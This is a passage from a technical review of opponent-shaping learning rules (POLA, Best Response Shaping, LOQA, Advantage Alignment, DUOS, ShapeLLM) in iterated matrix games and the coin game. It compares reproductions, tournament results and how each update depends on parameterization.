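The comparison between Best Response Shaping and POLA is not quite even. Best Response Shaping adds a self-play term to its training, and the paper proves that in a symmetric game this is equivalent to letting the two players share their rewards. Without the term, its coin-game agents failed to cooperate with themselves and exploited unconditional cooperators. Zhao and colleagues had excluded methods that change the agents' objectives, so the 0.33 comes partly from a kind of help that POLA doesn't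 get.

### A tree search that profits from defecting

A reciprocal policy should make cooperation the opponent's best reply. To test this, the Montreal group used Monte Carlo tree search to approximate the best reply to a fixed agent. Before each move, the search simulates continuations of the game against the agent's actual policy and picks the action with the highest estimated return.

By defecting some of the time, the tree search earned more against the POLA agents than an unconditional cooperator did. This held for all six agents, including the four that cooperated with themselves. The tree search always cooperated with the agents trained with Best Response Shaping.

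A tree search can miss the best reply, so its score is only a lower bound on the most an opponent could earn. This bound is enough to show that steady cooperation is not the best reply to the POLA agents. It is weaker evidence that the rival agents can't be exploited, since a better search might find a way.

The result seems to clash with POLA's strong score against the constant defector, but the agents' responses to individual moves explain how both can be true. The group counted what each side did in games between POLA agents and its own agents:

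| Probability that the agent cooperates | POLA | Best Response Shaping |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| After the opponent cooperates | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| After the opponent defects | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| After the opponent defects while the agent cooperates | 0.69 | 0.16 |

POLA agents seldom cooperate overall after an opponent defects, but they usually do if they were cooperating when it happened. Most defections by the rival agents were replies to a POLA agent's own defection, and a POLA agent that has started to defect tends to continue. A constant defector soon gets the agent to start defecting and gains little. An opponent that defects only occasionally can keep the agent cooperating and still take some of its coins.

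The average network policy that outer POLA learned in the IPD follows the same pattern. It often keeps cooperating after its opponent defects, but almost never cooperates after mutual defection. The leniency in the coin game is therefore unlikely to be specific to one group's training runs, although the estimate of 0.69 is based on only 72 cases in which a rival agent defected against a cooperating POLA agent. The POLA agents retaliated in 22 of these. When POLA agents defected against a cooperating rival, the rival retaliated in 798 of 950 cases.

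*Best Response Shaping* attributes the weakness to POLA's short look-ahead. A POLA agent models an opponent that takes one or two learning steps, so its training doesn't prepare it for an opponent that optimises for much longer. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of look-ahead, because the rival method also differs in its self-play term and in the range of opponents it trains against. Training POLA with more inner steps would be a more direct test, though memory limits the number of steps.

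The POLA agents had also stopped learning by the time of the test, and agents that kept updating might have responded to the tree search. The trained policies still failed at their purpose, which was to give a self-interested opponent a reason to cooperate.

### Ten more runs and larger grids

In *LOQA*, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) compared POLA with their own method, which shapes an opponent using an estimate of how much that opponent values each action. All four researchers had also worked on *Best Response Shaping*. They trained ten agents with each method and had them play the 3×3 coin game against each other and against fixed opponents.

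POLA agents averaged −0.03 against a constant defector, and LOQA agents averaged −0.05. The POLA figure matches the earlier test, but it comes from the same group, so it isn't an independent confirmation. LOQA agents earned 0.3 against themselves, compared with 0.35 for full cooperation. Aghajohari and colleagues conclude that LOQA does better than POLA in the coin game, but POLA did slightly better against the defector.

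LOQA's speed advantage is clearer. On an NVIDIA A100 graphics card, POLA needed 8 hours of training and LOQA needed 2, though the appendix gives only 15 minutes for LOQA's runs. Much of POLA's computation goes into differentiating through the opponent's learning steps, which LOQA avoids.

The same paper tests grids of up to 7×7 cells. On a larger grid, an agent needs more moves to reach a coin, so it is less likely to discover by accident that it can punish a theft. Aghajohari and colleagues trained three agents per method and grid size, and required them to do well both against each other and against a constant defector. They multiplied scores by the distance from the centre of the grid to a corner to make them comparable across grid sizes. Under the strictest standard, agents had to score at least 0.2 against each other and at least −0.2 against the defector after this normalisation.

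No POLA agent met that standard on any grid larger than 3×3. M-FOS, a method that learns by trial and error how to steer a learning opponent, failed on the same grids. All LOQA agents met the standard up to 6×6, and two of three did on 7×7. The standard isn't especially demanding on the smallest grid, where the distance is 2 and a raw score of 0.1 per step is enough. That is less than a third of the score for full cooperation.

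The test shows that POLA's published settings do not carry over to larger grids, but leaves open whether POLA could work there with other settings. Aghajohari and colleagues used POLA's 3×3 settings on every grid size and limited each run to 10 hours. They mostly kept LOQA's 3×3 settings too, but increased its batch size to reduce noise. They also chose the strictest standard based on LOQA's much higher returns on large grids, so the pass rates make the contrast look sharper than comparing scores would.

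### What the 2026 reproduction covers

Lee and colleagues, none of whom had worked on POLA, checked each existing method against its original paper before admitting it to their tournament. Outer POLA passed because their implementation matched the original code to within $10^{-9}$ and reproduced the published results.

Agreement this close rules out a coding error or an unusually lucky set of runs on one machine. It was also easier to achieve than for most methods, because outer POLA uses exact losses and Silent-Zebra had published both the code and the settings. The reproduction kept those settings, so it doesn't show how POLA performs without tuning.

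Other opponent-shaping methods did worse on these checks. LOQA learned its published tit-for-tat-like policy in one of three runs with the paper's settings, and in none of three with those in the released code. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) reported a similar policy in the IPD, averaged over ten runs. Lee and colleagues had to rebuild that experiment because the released code was written for other games, and they could not reproduce the policy in any of six runs. Both methods come from the group that criticised POLA, but the failed checks concern the IPD, not the coin-game results.

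The Montreal group's work is the only evidence from other researchers cited here on POLA-DiCE, the version for neural networks. It confirms that POLA agents stop cooperating with an opponent that always defects, but it does not confirm that they earn close to the maximum against each other.

### A tournament in the prisoner's dilemma

Lee and colleagues then entered a variant called POLA-OM* in a tournament. It is outer POLA, but it uses a model fitted to the opponent's actions instead of the opponent's real policy.

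In each pairing, two learners played 128 lifetimes, starting each one with fresh policies. A lifetime consisted of 50 matches of 20 rounds, and the learners updated their policies after every match. In each round, each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0.

The table shows what POLA-OM* and its opponents earned per round, next to the results for LOLA-OM, a version of LOLA with a fitted opponent model. SHAPER learns from its history how to steer other learners. M-FOS-H is a variant of M-FOS that is given past actions but not the opponent's policy. Zhou and colleagues' Reciprocator rewards an agent for returning good or bad treatment. COALA-PG* is a reconstruction of Meulemans and colleagues' method, and DUOS is Lee and colleagues' own learning rule.

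| Opponent | POLA-OM* | Its opponent | LOLA-OM | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 3.75 | 1.26 | 2.90 | 2.60 |
| Reciprocator | 2.28 | 1.24 | 2.72 | 2.47 |
| SHAPER | 1.59 | 1.61 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| DUOS | 1.48 | 1.28 | 2.76 | 2.58 |
| M-FOS | 1.36 | 1.43 | 1.53 | 1.66 |
| COALA-PG* | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.37 | 1.46 |
| M-FOS-H | 1.09 | 1.11 | 1.31 | 1.36 |

POLA-OM* earned 1.39 against LOLA-OM, which earned 1.34. Across all eight opponents, LOLA-OM averaged 1.96 and came second of nine, while POLA-OM* averaged 1.79 and came fifth.

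POLA-OM* exploited the naive learner. A tit-for-tat player can never finish ahead of its opponent, but POLA-OM* earned three times as much as the naive learner. If POLA-OM* never cooperated in a round when the naive learner defected, the two scores imply that both cooperated in about 38% of rounds, both defected in 12%, and POLA-OM* defected on a cooperating opponent in the other half. The naive learner still earned slightly more than the 1 point it would have got from constant mutual defection, so it was better off giving in. LOLA-OM got slightly less than full cooperation from the same opponent, which earned almost as much as LOLA-OM did.

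With most other shapers, POLA-OM* earned between 1.09 and 1.59, much closer to the payoff for mutual defection than for mutual cooperation. The two sides' payoffs imply that they cooperated at the same time in at most 30% of rounds against SHAPER, where the joint score was highest in this group, and at most 5% against M-FOS-H. Unwilling partners cannot fully explain these results, because DUOS managed a fairly even and profitable exchange with LOLA-OM but not with POLA-OM*.

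POLA-OM* was still hard to exploit. Its opponents earned an average of 1.33 a round, less than they did against any other entrant, and none finished more than 0.07 ahead of it. This is weaker evidence than the tree search, because none of these opponents had trained specifically against POLA-OM*. Lee and colleagues trained exploiters only against DUOS.

How well a shaper cooperates with unfamiliar opponents also depends on the test, so a poor result in one tournament is not a fixed property of its learning rule. Zhou and colleagues ran an earlier round robin in the IPD that included LOLA but not POLA. On a scale where full cooperation scores −1 and mutual defection −2, LOLA scored between −1.02 and −1.09 against itself, the Reciprocator, M-FOS and another shaper called M-MAML. In the 2026 tournament, however, LOLA-OM and M-FOS stayed far from cooperation.

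### Chicken, Stag Hunt and matching pennies

The other matrix games help show what kind of player POLA-OM* is. In Chicken, each player chooses to swerve or go straight. If both swerve, each gets 3. If only one swerves, that player gets 1 and the other gets 4. If neither swerves, both get 0. In Stag Hunt, two players who hunt the stag together get 4 each, but if one hunts the hare instead, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Matching pennies is zero-sum, so one player wins what the other loses.

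Lee and colleagues also paired each method with a copy of itself. They rescaled these self-play scores so that the worst tournament entrant in a game gets 0 and the best gets 1. The rescaled scores are therefore not cooperation rates.

| Game | POLA-OM*, score (rank) | LOLA-OM, score (rank) | POLA-OM*, self-play | LOLA-OM, self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.79 (5th of 9) | 1.96 (2nd) | 0.058 | 0.428 |
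| Chicken | 1.34 (6th of 7) | 1.49 (4th) | 0.079 | 0.516 |
| Stag Hunt | 3.60 (2nd of 7) | 3.55 (4th) | 0.782 | 0.554 |
| Matching pennies | 0.03 (4th of 7) | −0.08 (6th) | – | – |

In the prisoner's dilemma, POLA-OM* scored 0.058 with its copies, little better than the 0.031 that naive learners scored with theirs. DUOS had the top score and earned about 2.93 points a round in self-play. If the worst entrant earned close to the 1 point for mutual defection, POLA-OM*'s score corresponds to only about 1.1 points a round, and LOLA-OM's to about 1.8. POLA-OM* fell well short of the tit-for-tat pairs that the same kind of update produced in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

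In Chicken, POLA-OM* mostly went straight. The naive learner swerved, so POLA-OM* earned 3.87 and the learner 1.04. M-FOS and SHAPER also went straight, and POLA-OM* earned only 0.09 and 0.03 against them, although swerving would have guaranteed it at least 1. POLA-OM*'s average depended heavily on which opponents it faced. In a smaller group without SHAPER, Lee and colleagues replaced the DUOS rule they had trained on the prisoner's dilemma with one trained on Chicken, which swerves when the other player goes straight. This raised POLA-OM*'s average from 1.60 to 2.20.

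POLA-OM* did well in Stag Hunt, earning between 3.5 and 3.9 against every opponent except the Reciprocator, against which it earned 2.91. This is not evidence of reciprocity, because once both players hunt the stag, neither can gain by switching to the hare, so they need no threat of punishment to keep cooperating. POLA-OM* can evidently coordinate with unfamiliar agents when doing so is in its own interest.

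Matching pennies offers no opportunity to cooperate, so it directly measures resistance to exploitation. POLA-OM* lost at most 0.01 a round to any opponent, while LOLA-OM lost 0.16 to both M-FOS and DUOS.

### Why POLA-OM* failed with its copies

The tournament differs from the original experiments in several ways, some of which can explain why POLA does poorly against other algorithms but not why it does poorly against copies of itself. One such difference is the mix of opponents. POLA assumes that its opponents are naive learners, which is false for most of the field. But the assumption was also false when POLA agents played each other in the original experiments, and it did no harm there.

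Too little time to learn probably doesn't explain the result. Fifty matches allow 49 updates that affect later play, while Silent-Zebra's published commands give outer POLA only two updates with plain tables. If POLA-OM* had learned to cooperate with its copies that quickly, it would have averaged more than 2.9 points over the lifetime. Too many updates are a more serious concern, because nobody had shown that the cooperation lasts when outer POLA keeps updating.

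Lee and colleagues also changed the settings, rescaling the values tuned for the IPD at $f = 1.33$ to the range of payoffs in each game. In the prisoner's dilemma this range is five times as large, so they divided the step sizes by five and multiplied the KL penalty by five. This exactly offsets a change of units, but not the change in the relative sizes of the four payoffs. Zhao and colleagues had retuned outer POLA for other values of $f$. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rescaled inner step matches the step size of the tournament's naive learner. POLA-OM* therefore correctly models how that opponent learns, which may be why it steers the opponent so well.

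The largest change is in the quality of the opponent model. In the full-history IPD and the coin game, Zhao and colleagues' agents fitted their models to 20 million steps of play between updates. In the one-step IPD, they used perfectly fitted models. POLA-OM* has only 20 rounds to work from. When both players act at random, each of the four outcomes comes up about five times in a match, so the observed rate of cooperation after each one is typically off by around 0.22. But LOLA-OM uses the same information and fitting procedure and cooperated much more with copies of itself, so noisy models alone can't explain the gap either.

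POLA's large updates may make such errors more harmful. A LOLA-OM agent takes one gradient step on its estimated objective, while a POLA-OM* agent takes up to 5,000, so it can adapt closely to a wrong model. Its copy's model may then fall behind. An agent fits its model with 50 gradient steps of size 0.05 after the first match, but with only one after each later match. That one step can change a logit by at most 1 if the fit sums over the 20 rounds, or 0.05 if it averages them. An outer POLA update can move a probability from 0.5 to 0.995, which changes the logit by more than 5. To catch up with one such update, the model would need at least six matches if the fit sums, or more than a hundred if it averages, and by then the agent being modelled would have updated again.

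The copies may instead have tried to extort each other, as Meulemans and colleagues' LOLA agents did when they simulated many learning steps. Like those agents, POLA-OM* exploits naive learners and earns little with its copies in the prisoner's dilemma. It also doesn't swerve in Chicken, which fits this explanation. But it simulates only one learning step, so the cause can't be identical. Its long outer optimisation might have a similar effect, because it searches for the policy that gains most from an opponent about to give way.

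A few runs that need little compute could distinguish between these explanations. In the first, each POLA-OM* agent would read its copy's exact policy after every match, so it would not rely on a fitted model that could be inaccurate or out of date. If the agents then cooperated, that would suggest the fitted model had caused the failure. If they still failed, the next test could restore the original payoffs and settings and run outer POLA for 49 updates instead of two. If the agents failed there too, the published reciprocity would be a stage they pass through, even with full information.

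## Do later shaping methods still depend on parameterization?

Most of the newer shaping methods never compute a gradient step for the opponent, so the opponent's matrix $G_2$ does not appear in their updates. The agent's own matrix $G_1$ usually does, because the agent still updates its weights with an ordinary policy gradient. The main exception is the version of DUOS for small matrix games. These answers come from the update formulas rather than experiments, because the papers compare learning rules and not different parameterizations of one policy.

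### Best Response Shaping: an opponent that probes behaviour

*Best Response Shaping* simulates the opponent with a neural network called the detective, which approximates the best reply to the agent. The detective needs a description of the agent as input, and this description comes from the agent's behaviour rather than its weights. For each action the detective could take in the current state, a simulator plays a few short games in which the detective takes that action and then moves at random. The average returns from these games form the description.

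Two agents that behave identically produce the same expected returns, so the detective replies to both in the same way. With $\psi$ for the detective's weights and $R^1$ for the agent's return, the agent follows the gradient

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R^1 \sum_t (g_t + h_t)\Big],$$

where $g_t$ is the score of the agent's own action and $h_t$ is the derivative, with respect to the agent's parameters, of the log-probability of the detective's reply.

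The second term measures how the detective's reply changes with the agent's behaviour. It passes through the description but not through a learning step, because $\psi$ stays fixed while the agent updates. The formula therefore has no $G_2$. The detective's architecture can still affect which replies it learns, but the real opponent's weights are not used.

The agent's own parameterization matters because the agent updates with an ordinary policy gradient step. In the coin game, the two terms above also have separate Adam optimisers, so each weight has its own balance between playing well against the detective and influencing it.

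The detective's training also depends on parameterization, though less obviously. The detective trains against stored versions of the agent, with random noise added to their weights for variety. To first order, noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the weights gives the logits a covariance of $\sigma^2 G_1$. In the earlier three-weight network, the weights $(2, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12, 2, 2)$ give identical policies, but noise moves the two logits almost independently with the first weights (correlation 0.06) and almost together with the second (0.94). A detective trained on noisy copies of an agent with the second weights would train against few agents that treat the two states differently. This probably matters little in the coin game, where removing both the noise and the stored agents gave similar results with more variance.

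A network trained with plain gradient steps can still learn reciprocity. In a six-round IPD with the payoffs from the 2017 LOLA paper, a two-layer network trained this way learned tit-for-tat. Its opponent was a tree search that tried every sequence of actions, so the opponent's reply depended only on the agent's play. Without the self-play term, the agent defected in the first round but otherwise still copied its opponent.

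### LOQA: an opponent that acts on values

LOQA replaces the opponent's learning step with an assumption about how it chooses actions. The action value $Q^2(s,b)$ is the return that the opponent can expect if it takes action $b$ in state $s$. Aghajohari and colleagues assume that the opponent's policy is a softmax over these values:

$$\hat\pi^2(b|s) = \frac{\exp Q^2(s,b)}{\sum_{b'}\exp Q^2(s,b')}$$

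The agent can influence these values because they depend on how it will respond to each action. Its policy gradient therefore gains a second term:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^1_t\,(g_t+\hat h_t)\Big]$$

Here $A^1_t$ is the agent's advantage, $g_t$ is again the score of its action, and $\hat h_t$ is the derivative of $\log\hat\pi^2$ for the opponent's action with respect to agent 1's parameters.

With two actions, the opponent's predicted log-odds of cooperating are $Q^2(s,C) - Q^2(s,D)$. In the earlier example, the opponent cooperates half the time, and agent 1 cooperates with probability $a$ after the opponent cooperates and $b$ after it defects. At $f = 4/3$, this difference is $-\tfrac13 + 0.64(a-b)$, so LOQA predicts that the opponent will cooperate with probability 0.42 if $a = b$ and 0.58 if agent 1 plays tit-for-tat. The prediction is the same whether the opponent stores its policy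 in a plain table, a transformed table or a network.

It does depend on the units of reward. Multiplying all rewards by 3, which leaves the game unchanged, changes these predictions to 0.27 and 0.72, so the opponent seems much easier to influence. Rescaling the opponent's parameters has a similar effect in LOLA.

The softmax also doesn't model learning. It assumes the opponent already responds to its incentives, but a naive learner moves towards the better action one update at a time, and a constant defector never does. Aghajohari and colleagues say LOQA's main limitation is that it can't shape opponents that don't choose actions based on action values.

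The agent updates its own weights with Adam. Aghajohari and colleagues used a table of five logits in the IPD and a recurrent network in the coin game, so they never compared two parameterizations in the same game.

### Advantage Alignment: the opponent as a number

Duque and colleagues simplify LOQA's second term. They drop the softmax's denominator, which leaves the gradient of $Q^2$ with respect to agent 1's parameters. By the policy gradient theorem, this gradient contains only the scores of agent 1's later actions, each multiplied by the opponent's advantage $A^2$. Grouping the terms by agent 1's actions gives an ordinary policy gradient with a modified advantage:

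$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta\gamma\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A^1_k\Big)A^2_t$$

Here $\beta$ sets how sharply the opponent responds to its action values. The extra term favours actions that help the opponent if the agent has done well so far, and actions that hurt the opponent if the agent has done badly. The opponent enters this term only through $A^2_t$, which a critic can estimate from the opponent's rewards, so the opponent's parameters no longer appear.

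The paper also connects this formula to LOLA, and there the parameters come back. Its first theorem writes the LOLA update as a similar product of advantages, on the condition that the gradients $\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(b|s)$ for all actions and states are orthonormal. For a general parameterization, the inner products of these gradients would remain in the formula, and they carry the same information as $G_2$. The condition removes them by assumption. Taken literally, no ordinary policy can meet it. The probabilities in a state always sum to 1, so

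$$\sum_b \pi^2(b|s)\,\nabla_{\theta^2}\log\pi^2(b|s) = 0,$$

and vectors that cancel in this way can't be orthonormal. The theorem shows a resemblance between the two methods but doesn't make LOLA independent of the opponent's parameters.

The update still depends on how the agent's own policy is parameterized. Suppose both agents cooperate half the time in every state, with $f = 4/3$, $\gamma = 0.96$ and $\beta = 5$. The table shows how the formula above would change agent 1's logits, per unit of step size, when its policy is a plain table of logits and when that policy is transformed by $\mathbf{Q}^1$.

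| State (own action first) | Change in logit, plain table | Change in logit, with $\mathbf{Q}^1$ |
|---|---|---|
| DD | −1.3 | +7.2 |
| DC | +1.8 | +10.3 |
| CD | −2.8 | −4.2 |
| CC | +0.3 | +8.8 |
| Start | −0.1 | +8.4 |

With the plain table, the update moves the agent towards rewarding cooperation and punishing defection. With $\mathbf{Q}^1$, it makes the agent more cooperative even after mutual defection. Transforming the opponent's table instead would not change the update. These are the effects of a single small step, not a prediction of where training would end.

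### Does clipping the update help?

For larger problems, Duque and colleagues put $A^*$ into PPO's clipped objective, which stops rewarding an increase in an action's probability once the ratio of new to old probability exceeds $1+\epsilon$. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses the same combination for several agents in a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk. Each agent adds up the extra terms for all the others, and again needs only their advantages.

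Like POLA's penalty, the clipped ratio depends on the policy alone. But clipping only removes the incentive to go further, so it doesn't determine how far a step goes or undo one that went too far. For example, the earlier one-state agent starts at $p = 0.5$ and gains from raising $p$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$ and the same step size as before, it takes two steps and stops at 0.62 if it stores $p = \sigma(\theta)$. If it stores $p = \sigma(3\theta)$, its first step takes it to 0.905, and it stays there because the clipped objective is flat.

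With much smaller steps, both versions would stop just above 0.6, so clipping can reduce the dependence on parameters. But when states share weights, steps taken before the clip takes effect can still lead to different policies.

### Shaping what the other agent believes

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, the source of the general account of shaping terms mentioned earlier, applies that account to games with hidden roles. The other players observe the agent and try to infer its role. The method, D-BOS, models an observer's belief $b_t$ as a list of probabilities, one for each possible role $z$. After the agent takes action $a_t$, the observer updates by Bayes' rule:

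$$b_{t+1}^z = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t|o_t,z)\,b_t^z}{\sum_{z'}\pi_\theta(a_t|o_t,z')\,b_t^{z'}}$$

Suppose an observer gives two roles equal probability, and the agent takes an action that it would choose with probability 0.8 in the first role and 0.4 in the second. If the observer applies Bayes' rule to these probabilities, its belief in the first role rises to 2/3, whatever network it runs on. D-BOS chains several such updates, uses a critic to estimate how valuable the resulting beliefs are to the agent, and differentiates that value with respect to the agent's parameters $\theta$.

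But D-BOS requires the agent to assume that observers reason this way and know how it would act in each role. The agent also has to estimate what each observer believes the agent can see. The paper argues that the agent influences an observer only through the observer's beliefs, which further assumes that the observer's response to each role is fixed. D-BOS therefore shapes what others infer during a game, while LOLA and POLA shape how other agents' policies change through learning.

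The agent updates its own weights using PPO plus a correction. In one version, the program computes the belief gradient once, at the parameters used to play the games, and adds an equal share of it to each PPO step. The PPO gradient and the correction are both derivatives with respect to the agent's weights, so $G_1$ affects both.

### DUOS: asking for a change in log-odds

In matrix games, DUOS uses a meta-network that outputs target changes in the agent's log-odds rather than changes in its weights. After each match, it outputs one number between −1 and 1 for each of the five states. The meta-network takes as input how often each state occurred, what the opponent did, and the agent's own probabilities, rewards and payoff matrix, but not the policy network's weights.

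A separate procedure then finds weights that produce the requested change. Lee and colleagues use damped Gauss–Newton steps. If $u$ is the list of requested changes and $J$ the Jacobian of the log-odds, one step changes the weights by

$$\delta = J^\top(JJ^\top + \Lambda)^{-1}u,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a small damping term that keeps the matrix invertible. To first order, the log-odds then change by

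$$\Delta z \approx J\delta = G_1(G_1 + \Lambda)^{-1}u \approx u.$$

$G_1$ cancels almost completely. Suppose the rule prescribes a fall of 1 in every state. In the transformed table, an ordinary gradient step turned such a change into falls of 15 and a rise of 7. With Lee and colleagues' damping, one Gauss–Newton step in the same table would produce the prescribed fall to within about 0.0001. For a network, $J$ changes during the update, so after its three steps the procedure keeps the candidate with the smallest maximum error.

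For a given match and memory, DUOS therefore comes close to mapping one policy to another regardless of the weights. This requires a network that can adjust all five log-odds separately, which the single linear layer in the earlier example can't do because its logits obey a fixed relation. Lee and colleagues neither prove nor test invariance to parameterization, and their matrix-game agents all use the same small architecture. They make the update independent of which action is called 0 and which 1, but that is a symmetry of the game, not of the parameters.

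The rule also does not take the opponent's parameterization as an input, but that parameterization may have influenced what the rule learned. In the first stage of meta-training, naive learners made up 40% of the training mixture, and all of them stored their policies as plain tables of logits. The rule learned to steer opponents for which $G_2$ is the identity. It is an open question whether the rule would steer a naive learner with a transformed table equally well.

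The coin-game version works differently because a list of changes for every state would be too long. The positions of two players and two coins on a 3×3 grid already allow 6,561 combinations. Instead, the rule outputs a multiplier $\alpha_c$ for each of nine scenarios, defined by which coin each player last collected. The agent then updates its weights once with Adam, using the gradient

$$\sum_t \alpha_{c_t}\hat A_t\,g_t,$$

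where $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage and $g_t$ the score of the agent's action. The multipliers can change the weight of each scenario, but nothing in this step cancels $G_1$. After training, they all lay between 0.99 and 1.00, so the rule had learned an ordinary policy gradient with Adam.

### Language models that learn to shape

Differentiating through the learning step of a large language model would take a great deal of computation. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) avoids this with a method called ShapeLLM. Two copies of a small language model play matrix games, each producing one token per round, such as "C" or "D". Each training trial has five episodes of 20 rounds. The opponent updates its weights after every episode, while the shaper updates only at the end of the trial, to maximise its total reward over all five episodes.

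The shaper's prompt contains the last joint action and a running count of all earlier outcomes, but not the opponent's weights. If a way of playing makes the opponent learn something useful to the shaper, the shaper gets more reward in later episodes, and PPO reinforces that way of playing. The shaper doesn't need a formula for the opponent's update, but it does need many trials with an opponent that learns between episodes.

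The opponent's parameterization still matters because it affects how the opponent changes from one episode to the next, and the shaper learns from those changes. These experiments don't show how a shaper would do against a different kind of learner, because the naive opponent used the same base model as the shaper and also learned by PPO. The aim of shaping also depends on the game. The shapers exploited their opponents in the ordinary IPD but promoted cooperation in Stag Hunt.

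The shaper's own updates depend on its parameters too. Garcia Segura and colleagues train small adapters, which change the model through a product of two matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other leaves the policy the same but changes the next gradient step, as in the three-weight network.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) instead trains language models with Advantage Alignment, chosen partly because it scales well. The method needs an estimate of the opponent's advantages, but the shaper's objective doesn't have to span a series of opponent updates.

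### What each method assumes instead

| Method | What replaces the imagined parameter step | What it assumes about the opponent | The agent's own step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best Response Shaping | A detective that probes the agent's behaviour | It plays close to a best reply | Policy gradient |
| LOQA | A softmax over action values | It acts on its values, with a fixed sharpness | Policy gradient |
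| Advantage Alignment | A product of both agents' advantages | It acts on its values and learns to raise its return | Policy gradient, often clipped |
| D-BOS | Bayes' rule | It infers roles from known action probabilities | PPO with a correction |
| DUOS, matrix games | A rule learned from many lifetimes | It resembles the training opponents | Log-odds changes fitted by Gauss–Newton |
| DUOS, coin game | A rule learned from many lifetimes | It resembles the training opponents | Adam step |
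| ShapeLLM | Real updates by a learning opponent | It learns between episodes | PPO |

Several of these assumptions are easier to check than LOLA's. An agent can observe whether its opponent cooperates more when cooperation brings a higher return, but it can't infer $G_2$ from the opponent's current behaviour alone. The assumptions aren't always more accurate, because LOLA's prediction is exact for a naive learner whose weights, payoffs and step size are known, while LOQA's softmax is not.
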